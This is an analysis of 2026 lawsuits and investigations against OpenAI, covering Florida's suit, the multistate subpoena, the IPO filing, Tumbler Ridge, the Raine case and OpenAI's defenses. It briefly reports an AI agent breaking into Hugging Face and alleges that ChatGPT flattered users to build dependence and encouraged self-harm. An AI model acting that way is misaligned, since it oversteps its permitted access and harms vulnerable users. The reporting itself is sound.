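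OpenAI's reply to Florida was almost entirely about children. A spokesperson, Kayla Wood, expressed sympathy for families who had lost a child and said that OpenAI had "industry leading protections and policies" for minors. She listed a more protective version of ChatGPT for minors, age prediction, a default to that version when OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, and tools for parents. All of these existed by June, though outside testers later found gaps in them. They don't address Florida's claims that ChatGPT gave adults bad medical and tax advice and helped them plan violence.

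When Uthmeier announced his investigation, OpenAI had said of the Florida State shooting that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available online and did not encourage anything illegal. *Multiple US states subpoena OpenAI over ChatGPT user safety amid IPO push* (Mealha, 2026) reports that after the civil suit, the company added that its models had repeatedly urged the individuals involved to seek help from mental health professionals, and that it had cooperated with the police. This helps OpenAI on the charge of encouragement but may hurt it on the charge of negligence, because a user whom ChatGPT repeatedly sends to a professional has presumably shown signs of trouble, and Florida can ask why the conversation continued.

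### The confidential IPO filing, 8 June

When Florida sued, The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reported that OpenAI was preparing to file for an IPO within weeks and that analysts expected a valuation of up to $1 trillion.

On 8 June, OpenAI published *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), an announcement of one short paragraph followed by a legal notice. An S-1 is the registration document that a company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, and its main part is the prospectus. Companies can submit a draft confidentially so that SEC staff can comment on it before investors and competitors read it, but they must publish it at least 15 days before they start presenting the offering to investors.

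OpenAI said it announced the submission because it expected the news to leak. It had not decided when to list and thought it might "be a while", since some of the things it wanted to do, which it did not specify, would probably be easier as a private company. Submitting a draft allowed it to list sooner if that turned out to be better.

Several outlets give 8 June as the filing date, but OpenAI said only that it had submitted the draft "recently", so the draft may predate Florida's suit. Because the draft was confidential, outsiders could not check whether it mentioned the suit or how it described the company's legal risks.

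In *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*, Méndez and Seetharaman (2026) reported that a source had told Reuters the IPO could come as early as September and value the company at up to $1 trillion. OpenAI had described a slower, vaguer timetable, which proved more accurate, since the company now plans to list in 2027.

OpenAI had competitive reasons to start going public in June, regardless of the lawsuits. If it waited too long, it would be asking for money from investors who had already bought its rivals' shares. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had filed confidentially a week earlier (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic*), and SpaceX, which owns the rival chatbot Grok, was about to list. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Joins a Massive AI IPO Pipeline Now Worth $3.6 Trillion* (2026)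 valued SpaceX at about $1.8 trillion, Anthropic at $965 billion and OpenAI at $852 billion.

In its complaint, Florida had already attributed the rise in OpenAI's valuation, from about $17 billion to more than $850 billion in less than four years, to deceit and the exploitation of users' data and safety. The state is using the valuation to argue motive, and a successful IPO would give it a larger figure to show a jury. A higher valuation could also affect punitive damages, since courts often consider the defendant's wealth when setting them. But growth is weak evidence of deceit, because an honest company with a popular product would have grown too.

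### The multistate subpoena, 12 June

On 11 June, days after the announcement, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI and Altman in a US court, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter to kill herself. OpenAI received the subpoena on 12 June.

New York's attorney general sent it on behalf of the coalition. A subpoena does not accuse a company of anything. State investigators use one to get documents before they decide whether to sue, settle or drop the matter. According to Méndez and Seetharaman's source, this one asked for records on:

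- advertising
- user engagement and retention
- the handling of consumer and health data
- activities related to minors and older people
- deep learning models, the type of software behind ChatGPT
- internal company policies

The request for engagement and retention records matters most to the eight states' later claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to build dependence. If OpenAI measured how flattery affected the time people spent on ChatGPT, investigators would expect to find the results in these records. The requests about health data and older people go beyond the eight suits, which concentrate on children and false claims of safety.

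Reports differ on how many states are investigating OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026) gives the figure in its title and credits the Wall Street Journal with breaking the story. ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*, which relies on the New York Times, mentions only "several" states and names New York and Colorado among the leaders. The two reports are compatible, because "several" may be a cautious word for a number the Times had not confirmed.

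OpenAI acknowledged the subpoena but declined to name the states. The Associated Press emailed a dozen attorneys general on 13 June and had heard from none of them when it published its report, ABC News' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as IPO looms* (2026). The investigation's existence is therefore certain, but its size is less so. The June reports also don't establish whether the eight states that sued in October were part of it. If they were, they sued within four months without waiting for the joint investigation to finish.

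OpenAI said that it took the attorneys general's concerns seriously and would "engage constructively" with their offices. In a longer statement to the Associated Press, it cited age prediction, parental tools, its ban on advertising that targets children, and safeguards that direct minors and people in difficulty to real-world help. It had given a similar list in reply to Florida 12 days earlier. The Next Web objected that OpenAI did not say when it had introduced the safeguards or how they worked. That criticism is fair, although OpenAI had described most of them in its own posts and help pages. More importantly, the statement did not address engagement or health data, two of the main subjects of the subpoena.

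The Next Web also expected OpenAI would have to disclose an investigation of this size in its prospectus. An investigation is harder for investors to price than a lawsuit. Florida has set out its claims and a maximum penalty per violation, but the coalition has not yet said publicly which law it thinks OpenAI broke.

### Tumbler Ridge and British Columbia's suit, September

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. The attack at the town's secondary school killed eight people, including an educator and five children aged 11 to 13, and wounded 27 others, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

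OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier because of the content of its conversations but did not tell the police. The shooter got around the ban by opening a second account. Altman apologized to the town in April. Victims' families filed seven lawsuits that month, and survivors filed 30 more in the first week of September, as The New York Times (2026) reported.

The province announced in July that it would sue as well, and filed its case on 21 September in federal court in San Francisco. According to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026), the province's main allegation is that reviewers at OpenAI recommended referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and the company's leaders overruled them. The province argues that a single phone call could have prevented the attack.

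Unlike most claims against OpenAI, British Columbia's main argument concerns what people at the company knew and decided. It would hold even if every answer ChatGPT gave had been harmless. If an internal message shows reviewers asking to call the police and managers refusing, a jury will not need a technical explanation to understand it.

Proving that the call would have made a difference is harder. The province would have to show what the police could and would have done if they had received a report of alarming conversations eight months before the attack. Requiring companies to report such users would also have a drawback, since many people write disturbing things to a chatbot without intending to act on them. OpenAI has since introduced alerts for parents of banned teenagers, but these would not help with an adult or an unlinked account.

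The province also alleges that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe and that its protections were "inadequate and unenforced". This part of the case closely resembles the American states' suits.

Nobody outside OpenAI has published the conversations. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the province had asked for them and OpenAI had refused. In its statement on the suit, OpenAI called the shooting an "unspeakable tragedy" and promised to keep working with governments and police, but did not respond to the allegation about its reviewers. If the case goes ahead, the court can order the company to hand over the records.

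OpenAI first responded to the families' lawsuits by asking a US judge to send them to Canada, a request it had made by 2 September, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). In mid-September it moved to dismiss dozens of the claims on the ground that they belong there. It argues that the police officers, school officials, mental health workers and victims are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel them to testify. It also argues that the cases raise questions about the province's institutions, including its policing, schools and gun regulation.

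The argument about witnesses is somewhat persuasive, particularly on whether the police could have stopped the attack. But the province that runs or oversees many of those institutions has chosen to sue in California. Sharma says OpenAI decided in the United States not to report the account, and the employees involved are presumably there too. Money may also be a factor for both sides, because Canadian law caps damages for pain and suffering, and American juries can award far more. The province has promised to spend any proceeds on the community, including a replacement for the school.

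### Private injury suits and Proceeding No. 5431

Families and individual users sued OpenAI well before any state did. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, filed their case in San Francisco in August 2025, and Florida cites it at length. In May 2026, the widow of a man killed at Florida State University sued in federal court in Florida. Other plaintiffs say long conversations with ChatGPT left them or a relative with delusions.

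California's state courts have grouped many of these cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. California uses coordination when similar lawsuits are pending in different counties. One judge handles the preliminary work, including shared disputes about evidence and law, so that OpenAI does not have to produce the same documents or argue the same motion in each case. Each plaintiff still has a separate case and must prove their own injury.

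Coordinating the lawsuits reduces OpenAI's legal costs, but it also means that one ruling can affect many cases. If the judge decides that the plaintiffs can treat ChatGPT as a product, for instance, the decision could help all of them, while a ruling for OpenAI could hurt them as much. Lawyers on both sides of coordinated cases often use the first few trials to estimate what the remaining cases are worth.

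Tech Justice Law, which brings and campaigns for cases against technology companies, had already filed a dozen complaints against OpenAI in California's state courts with other law firms. On 14 October, the day the eight states sued, it filed four more in San Francisco, for James Gates, Garrett Works, Mariah Hill and Mathias Habib. It expects them to join proceeding No. 5431, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

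A mother and her two children had sued a day earlier in the federal court for Northern California over OpenAI's collection of children's data. In their proposed class action, a few named plaintiffs ask to represent everyone in the same position. To certify the class, a judge must find that the members' claims are similar enough to decide together. This is easier to show for data collection, where a company treats users much alike, than for suicides, where every history is different. A certified class could be very large, since Florida alone alleges tens of thousands of users under 13.

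Bernard and Hendrix count 13 new complaints against OpenAI on 13 and 14 October, including those of the eight states. They suggest that the states' settlement with Meta in August may have encouraged attorneys general to pursue other technology companies.

### Copyright cases and the dispute with Musk

OpenAI also faces claims from authors, publishers and other copyright owners, who accuse it of using their work without permission, chiefly to train its models. On 15 October, *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026), a post on the AI litigation tracker Chat GPT Is Eating the World, listed 29 copyright suits, some of them proposed class actions. These suits matter to investors alongside the injury cases because any damages would come out of the same funds.

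In May 2026, shortly before the IPO filing, a federal jury in Oakland rejected a lawsuit by Elon Musk, easing one threat to OpenAI. Musk, who co-founded the company and now runs a competitor, had accused Altman of abandoning its nonprofit purpose. The jury took less than two hours to find that he had filed too late. Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. The verdict gives OpenAI little help against the states because it was based on timing. The states also make a different argument about the company's nonprofit origins, alleging that they contributed to a misleading impression of safety.

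### How many cases OpenAI faces

Published totals vary widely, even over a few months.

| Date in 2026 | What the count covers | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Suits over harm linked to ChatGPT | More than 20 | NPR |
| Early September | Suits by Tumbler Ridge families and survivors only | 37 | The New York Times |
| 15 October | Injury and state suits in the United States | About 80 | Chat GPT Is Eating the World |
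| 15 October | Copyright suits in the United States | 29 | Chat GPT Is Eating the World |

Much of the difference comes from new cases. The 30 new Tumbler Ridge suits, British Columbia's case and the 13 complaints from mid-October add up to 44. If the tracker's total of about 80 includes all of them, more than half of its cases were less than seven weeks old.

The totals also depend on how lawyers file. Each survivor or family from Tumbler Ridge can bring a separate suit, so that one attack accounts for 37 cases, while a class action on behalf of thousands of children counts as one. A coordinated proceeding can be counted as one case or as all the cases within it. The tracker describes its total of 80 as unofficial, and the figure is best treated as approximate.

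The tracker also wrongly lists Pennsylvania as a state that, like Florida, had already sued OpenAI. The complaint it links to is against Character Technologies, a separate company whose Character.AI service offers chatbots with invented personalities. Pennsylvania accuses the company of practicing medicine without a license after a chatbot claimed to be a licensed professional. Excluding Pennsylvania, nine states had sued OpenAI by mid-October, and California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in made it ten in November.

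The number of cases is a poor guide to how much OpenAI might have to pay. The 37 Tumbler Ridge suits depend largely on OpenAI's decision not to call the police, and a ruling that it had no duty to call them could defeat most of the suits at once. A state can seek a penalty for every violation that affected its residents, so Florida's suit alone could cost OpenAI more than dozens of private ones.

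## OpenAI's statement of October 2026, claim by claim

OpenAI answered the eight suits on 14 October, the day the states filed them, with a three-sentence statement from its spokesperson Drew Pusateri. Dominican Republic Post's *Why are eight US states suing OpenAI?* (2026), an Al Jazeera article, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* print almost identical versions. Pusateri first says that ChatGPT has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that many rival products do not. He then concedes that "no system can be perfect" and promises more safeguards like ChatGPT's existing parental controls, break reminders and model protections. Finally, he offers to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry", not just one company.

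OpenAI also gave the Associated Press some supporting facts, which Levy reports. ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, and users under 18 need permission from a parent or guardian. Nearly nine in ten teenagers who use it do so for learning, information, skill-building or productivity. On average, teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it.

### "Industry-leading"

The claim that many other AI products lack these protections is probably true, but it sets a low bar, because the market includes many small apps whose makers have never built an alert for parents. "Industry-leading" is a stronger claim, and whether it holds against OpenAI's main rivals depends on which protection one compares.

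OpenAI's minimum age is typical. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion*. Anthropic's 2025 terms limited Claude to adults, and Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations for under-18s in November 2025. Google, by contrast, began opening its Gemini chatbot that year to children under 13 whose parents supervise their accounts.

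An adults-only rule is stricter on paper, but it may protect a determined 15-year-old less. If she enters a false date of birth and nobody notices, she gets a product that has no teenage version. OpenAI makes a broader argument for letting teenagers in with *Why teens deserve access to safe AI*, published in July 2026, which compares keeping them away from AI until adulthood to asking an earlier generation to stay off the internet until 18. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by contrast, calls on OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until the company can offer them a safe version.

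Other products also alert parents. Meta AI already did so for conversations about self-harm when OpenAI extended ChatGPT's alerts to eating disorders in August, according to iGeeksBlog's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens with Study Hours, homework nudges*. The specialist mental health apps that the institute tested reached parents faster than ChatGPT did, though this is harder for a general chatbot with over a billion users.

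A product can lead its industry in safety and still be unsafe. The institute scored ChatGPT for Teens against eight principles, and the best mark it gave was "moderate risk", for fairness and trustworthiness. The marks are based on a fixed standard, not a comparison with competitors, so they do not refute OpenAI's claim. OpenAI could support the claim by publishing results from the same tests on several chatbots, such as the share of minors each one mistakes for adults.

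A favorable comparison with rivals would help OpenAI more with parents choosing a chatbot than with a jury. The states allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was dangerous, which could be true even if every rival were more dangerous.

### Ages 13 and over, with a parent's permission

This accurately describes OpenAI's rule, but many children do not follow such rules. The Youth AI Safety Institute reports a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17, in which nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion, including 36% of the 9-year-olds. The institute concludes that age limits do not appear to be working.

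The survey covers all chatbots, so it does not show how many children under 13 use ChatGPT, but the number is unlikely to be small. In a separate survey, the Youth AI Safety Institute's 2026 AI Census, 40% of 9- to 17-year-olds mentioned ChatGPT, far more than mentioned any other consumer chatbot.

The permission requirement is even weaker, because ChatGPT does not check for permission at sign-up. A parent who reads that under-18s need permission may reasonably assume that OpenAI asks for it. The states already argue that the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings contribute to a false impression of safety, and they could argue the same about an unenforced permission rule. OpenAI can reply that it never promised to verify permission and that parents share responsibility for what their children install.

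### Nearly nine in ten teenagers

The figure comes from a post OpenAI published in July, a month before ChatGPT for Teens existed. OpenAI said that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for one of the four purposes "in a single week". It did not explain in the post how it sorted conversations into categories or decided which users were teenagers.

The categories are broad. "Information" could cover a question about a bus timetable or the side effects of a drug, and it might also cover some of the conversations in the lawsuits. For example, one of the private suits that Iowa cites concerns a teenager who allegedly asked whether a combination of drugs was safe.

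The figure also counts people, not conversations. The nine in ten include a girl who gets help with one algebra problem and spends the rest of the week telling ChatGPT that she wants to die. OpenAI could give a clearer picture by publishing the share of teenagers' time or messages that goes to each kind of use.

An independent survey suggests how much the uses can overlap. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) found that just over half of American teenagers said they had used chatbots for help with schoolwork and 12% said they had received emotional support from one. Pew asked about all chatbots and any past use, so its numbers are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. But if both applied to the same 100 teenage ChatGPT users, 90 would use it for learning or the like and 12 would have turned to it for emotional support. Only 10 would be outside the first group, so at least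 two of the 12, and possibly all of them, would be in both.

OpenAI's figure still helps describe the typical teenager, and other evidence is consistent with it. When the institute's survey of 1,211 young people asked which one platform they could not live without, only 4% chose ChatGPT, while 32% of teenagers chose YouTube. Only 11% of teenagers who use AI said they enjoy it "a lot". The institute suggests that they may treat it as a tool, like a search engine. These results are some evidence that ChatGPT does not make most of its young users dependent, but the states do not need to show that it affects most of them.

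### Under 15 minutes a day

OpenAI released this figure on 7 October in its first report on how teenagers use ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News. The Youth AI Safety Institute published its "unacceptable risk" rating the same day. OpenAI also reported that less than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for over three hours without stopping, which matters more to the lawsuits.

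Average use can be low even if some users spend hours a day on ChatGPT. If 98 of 100 teenagers spend 10 minutes a day on it and the other two spend four hours, the average is about 15 minutes.

| Group | Minutes each per day | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 98 light users | 10 | 980 |
| 2 heavy users | 240 | 480 |
| All 100 | 14.6 on average | 1,460 |

The average is under 15 minutes, as OpenAI says, but the two heavy users account for a third of the total time. If one of them is in crisis, the average doesn't show it. The lawsuits are mostly about heavy users in crisis, because testers have found ChatGPT less safe in long conversations and several plaintiffs say their delusions grew during them.

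Two percent is also a lot of people on a product this large. The Decoder put ChatGPT's underage users at about 100 million a week, so if only 1% of them had three-hour sessions, that would be a million children. The true number could be higher or lower, partly because Reuters does not say whether the 2% refers to a day, a month or some other period.

In the institute's survey, teenagers who had used AI the previous day reported spending about an hour on it, four times OpenAI's average. The two numbers could both be right if OpenAI averages over all its teenage accounts, including those that are idle on a given day. If 25 of every 100 teenagers use ChatGPT for an hour and the other 75 don't use it, the average is 15 minutes. The survey also covered every AI service and relied on teenagers' memory. It is still more useful than OpenAI's average to a parent who wants to know how long a session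 lasts.

The average also depends on whom OpenAI counts as a teenager. It presumably excludes teenagers whom the age prediction software misclassifies as adults. If those teenagers use ChatGPT more than others, perhaps because they registered as adults to avoid restrictions, the true average is higher.

### Break reminders

Pusateri named break reminders as one of three existing safeguards, and OpenAI's October report gave some evidence that they work. When a reminder appeared in a teenager's conversation, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes nearly half the time.

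That means the teenager carried on in slightly more than half of these conversations. It is unclear how many of the others stopped because of the reminder, since long chats often end on their own. If 40 of every 100 conversations would have ended within those five minutes anyway, and just under 50 did, the reminder stopped fewer than ten. OpenAI could measure the effect by withholding the reminder from a random group of long conversations and comparing them with the rest, although it might hesitate to do this with children. It could instead vary when the reminder appears.

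Users can also end a chat without leaving ChatGPT. In the institute's tests, the count toward a reminder seemed to restart whenever a tester opened a new chat. This fits poorly with press coverage of the feature's launch. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reported that reminders come after 90 minutes of use within a three-hour period, which sounds like a limit on total time.

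If OpenAI told parents that the reminder tracks total time and it does not, the states would have a small but clear example of the specific, false safety assurances they allege. But the testers used few accounts, and OpenAI may have been rolling the feature out gradually or may count minutes of use differently.

According to the same report, teenagers with access to ChatGPT for Teens sent more messages about education. OpenAI launched the new version in August, just before the American school year, when teenagers would send more such messages anyway, so the increase may not show that the new version encourages studying. The finding is stronger evidence if OpenAI compared these teenagers with others who did not yet have the new version in the same weeks.

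### "No system can be perfect"

OpenAI is right that a chatbot used by over a billion people will sometimes give a bad answer, and a court is unlikely to demand that it never do so. But the states accuse OpenAI of more than failing to prevent every harmful conversation, so this reply does not fully answer them.

The states' main accusation is different. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* points out that these are not primarily product liability suits and may depend on whether judges and juries believe OpenAI told the truth about its product. A company can lawfully sell an imperfect product if it is honest about the defects, but it may break consumer protection law if it hides what it knows, even if its product is much better.

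OpenAI's statements before the suits matter more than its October 2026 statement, which came too late to have warned anyone in the complaints. When OpenAI launched parental controls in September 2025, it admitted that people could bypass its guardrails. Such admissions help OpenAI, particularly if parents were likely to see them, but they help less if they appeared in blog posts while the app store listing gave a simple age rating.

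The concession also does not address the charge that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose. In its statement, OpenAI presents the harm as something that happened even though it tried hard to prevent it, while the states say OpenAI accepted the harm to keep people using ChatGPT.

### Rules for "the entire AI industry"

OpenAI's appeal for industry-wide rules has a reasonable argument behind it. An injunction against OpenAI would not bind its competitors, and a teenager who finds ChatGPT too restrictive can quickly switch to another chatbot. If that chatbot has weaker protections, OpenAI would lose a customer and the teenager would be no safer. A law that covered every chatbot would avoid this problem.

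Mike Hilgers, Nebraska's attorney general, responded that the suit holds OpenAI to the same standards under Nebraska law as any other company, according to Dominican Republic Post. Consumer protection laws already cover the whole industry, and states have used them against other technology companies. New Mexico, for instance, won a case against Meta under its own statute, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*. New legislation would normally apply only to future conduct, so it could replace an injunction but would not compensate a family or punish a false claim made in 2025.

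In August, after settling with nearly every state over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram, Meta urged its competitors to adopt the measures it had accepted. Fortune describes OpenAI's appeal as similar, but Meta had already bound itself and wanted its rivals to face the same requirements. OpenAI has not agreed to anything with the eight states, so it is asking them to consider legislation instead of a lawsuit, or at least alongside one.

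The statement does not say which policies OpenAI would consider "pragmatic". In its July post, OpenAI is slightly more specific. It calls for global standards on young people's use of AI, developed through a dedicated AI safety institute, and for free policies and tools that other developers can build into their systems. Such standards could spread good practice quickly, but companies can ignore them without penalty unless a law makes them compulsory.

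OpenAI's record on legislation gives some support to both its defenders and its critics. Defenders can say that the company wants one clear set of rules and accepts strict ones for children, while critics can say that it supports state rules mainly when it helps write them. In its March 2025 proposals for the White House's AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures and offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government in return. In January 2026 it joined Common Sense Media in proposing a California ballot measure to protect children who use AI, after the two had drafted competing versions.

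Federal legislation could limit what states can do, but it is not clear that the 2025 proposals would have stopped these suits. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing officials to challenge state AI laws in court and to draft a federal law overriding them. Under the order, the draft was to leave states' child-safety protections in place.

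The eight states also rely mostly on general laws against deception, which a federal ban on state AI regulation might not cover, depending on its wording. Such a ban would be more likely to block their requests to halt the testing of advanced models and the development of self-improving ones, because those requests come closest to regulating AI itself.

### What changed since June, and what OpenAI still has not answered

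Parts of the October statement repeated what OpenAI had said in June. It had called its protections for minors "industry leading" in its reply to Florida, and it had cited its tools for parents both in that reply and when the coalition of states subpoenaed it. Both June responses also listed age prediction, which is not among the three safeguards that Pusateri named in October. A week before the October statement, the Youth AI Safety Institute had reported that its testers could not get the software to recognize a self-declared 13-year-old. The omission may be unrelated, since the statement was short and "age-appropriate model protections" could include age prediction.

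OpenAI also changed its offer to the states. In June it said it would engage constructively with the attorneys general investigating it. In October it proposed to work with states on policy, which is more a matter for legislators than for the attorneys general who had just sued.

The statement's protections are all for young people, but the suits also concern adults. *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* (Katz, 2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT exposed children "and other vulnerable users" to dangerous advice. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* puts the total number of users at 1.2 billion. If about 100 million of them are minors, age-specific protections cover roughly one user in twelve. A content filter for teenagers does not protect an adult who follows bad medical advice or whose delusion ChatGPT reinforces, and better parental controls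 would not address the charge that OpenAI misled adults about how accurate and reliable ChatGPT is.

The three sentences do not mention children's data, which Bernard and Hendrix treat as the second main claim in the suits. The age rule that OpenAI described to the Associated Press may help the states more than the company on this claim. If users under 18 need a parent's permission and OpenAI does not check for it, the states can ask on what basis it collected those users' data.

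OpenAI responded on AI agents separately from Pusateri's three sentences. By 17 October it had told the Associated Press that it was reviewing what it calls "misaligned models" and had found nothing close to the July incident, in which an agent broke into Hugging Face, according to Fortune. That does not rule out less severe incidents. The states are also unlikely to accept the findings of OpenAI's own review, since their complaint is partly that the company's testing was inadequate.

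OpenAI's most concrete promises that month concerned schoolwork. A week before the suits, it announced a planner for college applications, new flashcards and quizzes, and a council of teenagers to advise it on AI. The council might eventually influence how ChatGPT treats young users. The other additions support OpenAI's case for letting teenagers use ChatGPT by making it more useful to students, but they do not address the states' claims.

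## How OpenAI can defend itself in court

OpenAI can ask a judge to dismiss a lawsuit by arguing that the plaintiff would lose even if every allegation were true. It can also file an answer that admits or denies each allegation and lists its defenses. Coverage of the eight October suits has dealt mostly with the complaints and OpenAI's press statement, so the company's filings in older cases are the best guide to how it will defend itself.

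### Florida's case goes to federal court and back

OpenAI's first step against Florida was to move the case from Highlands County to federal court on 2 July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT as a 'public nuisance'*. A defendant can do this when a case raises a question of federal law. OpenAI argued that one of Florida's ten counts depends on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, and that the federal court could therefore hear the other nine as well. The company called the act's application to "artificial intelligence research services" a novel question.

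Florida called the move to federal court "preposterous". The state said it had cited the federal act only to support a claim under Florida law, and it asked Judge Aileen Cannon to make OpenAI pay the state's legal costs, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). By 10 September Cannon had sent the case back to state court. She found she had no jurisdiction over state consumer protection claims based on the violation of a federal law, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). She also rejected complete preemption, the doctrine that a few federal statutes displace state law so fully that any claim in their field counts as federal.

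According to Duane Morris' *New York State Court of Mind* (2025), a federal court in New York had done much the same in 2025 with that state's suit over an Allstate data breach, even though the suit alleged violations of three federal statutes. Neither ruling binds federal judges elsewhere, but both are bad signs for any attempt to move the eight October suits to federal court, since those suits rely mainly on state law. OpenAI would have a good reason to try, because the federal courts can send related cases to one judge for pretrial work, while nobody can combine cases from different states' courts.

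In state court, Florida asked on 28 September for a temporary injunction, which would apply before any trial. Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe* that the state wants to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. Uthmeier argues that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as under deliberation, and no hearing date or ruling has become public.

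Courts usually grant such orders only to a plaintiff who is likely to win and would suffer if the court waited. A California judge has already issued a far narrower emergency order against OpenAI. In April 2026, Judge Harold Kahn told the company to keep one man's account locked until a hearing in May, after his former girlfriend said he had used ChatGPT to harass her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That order protected a known person from a known user and put almost no burden on OpenAI, while the order Florida wants would affect every minor in the state and the company's research.

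### What a state has to prove

A family suing over a death must prove that ChatGPT helped cause it, while a state suing over deception usually has to prove that OpenAI said something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about a point important enough to affect what consumers did.

In several of the eight states, the consumer protection statute applies even if the company's claim misled no one. Arizona's and West Virginia's apply whether or not anyone "has in fact been misled, deceived or damaged". Kansas law has a similar clause about consumers who were not misled. In Iowa, an attorney general seeking an injunction or refunds generally does not have to prove that consumers relied on the statement, that they lost anything, or that the company meant to deceive them.

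Suppose OpenAI told parents that a safety feature always worked, but it failed one time in four. A mother whose son never needed the feature would have no injury to sue over, but the state could still sue on behalf of everyone who received the assurance, including her. Now suppose a teenager died after the feature failed, and neither he nor his parents had seen the assurance. His family could argue that the product was defective, but his death would not by itself prove that OpenAI had deceived anyone.

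OpenAI's state of mind still matters. Arizona, like Florida, reserves civil penalties for willful violations. To win a claim based on an omission, Arizona and Iowa must also show that the company concealed a fact intending others to rely on the concealment. The states' whistleblowers would be important witnesses on that point.

Even where the deception statute does not require harm, a state must show a loss to get damages and an actual interference with the community's health to prove a public nuisance. Florida's negligence and product liability counts also require an injury, so OpenAI can use the same defenses against them that it uses against families.

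### Causation and misuse in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine's parents sued on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT advised their son on suicide methods and offered to help draft his note, according to the law journal article *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). They also say that OpenAI had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This argument is much stronger than Florida's vague proposal for a safer chatbot because it names a specific measure OpenAI already knew how to build.

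In its court response on 25 November 2025, OpenAI called Adam's death a tragedy but said that a full reading of his chats showed ChatGPT had not caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public cannot check them.

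Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts do not settle the case, because California law requires the defendant's conduct to be a substantial factor in the harm, not the sole cause. His parents can say that safeguards exist for users with his history. Still, a jury could see that history as another explanation for his death, and the 100 referrals make it harder to argue that ChatGPT simply urged him on. The family's lawyers point to other messages in which ChatGPT allegedly discouraged him from seeking help. Much will depend on what it wrote in the last conversations, since a dangerous answer in April would be hard to excuse by pointing to a referral made in January.

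OpenAI also said that Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). The company relied on its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission and prohibited them from using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards.

This defense is weak because misuse generally excuses a manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT and did not check whether their parents had agreed. It also knew that some users talked about suicide, since it trained the model to refer them to help. Minors can usually cancel a contract as well, so the terms are a weak basis for blaming a 16-year-old. They are even weaker against a state, which never agreed to them and is suing over what OpenAI told the public.

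In the lawsuits over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI also argues that it is not liable for someone else's crime. It says that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that, in motions to dismiss three of the suits, OpenAI also argues that a chatbot's maker is not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not legally a product and so cannot be a defective one.

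OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT provided factual information is strong if the gunman asked questions that any search engine would have answered, but weaker if he also revealed why he wanted the answers. OpenAI would find it harder to claim ignorance about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, whose account it had banned months earlier because of what the shooter wrote.

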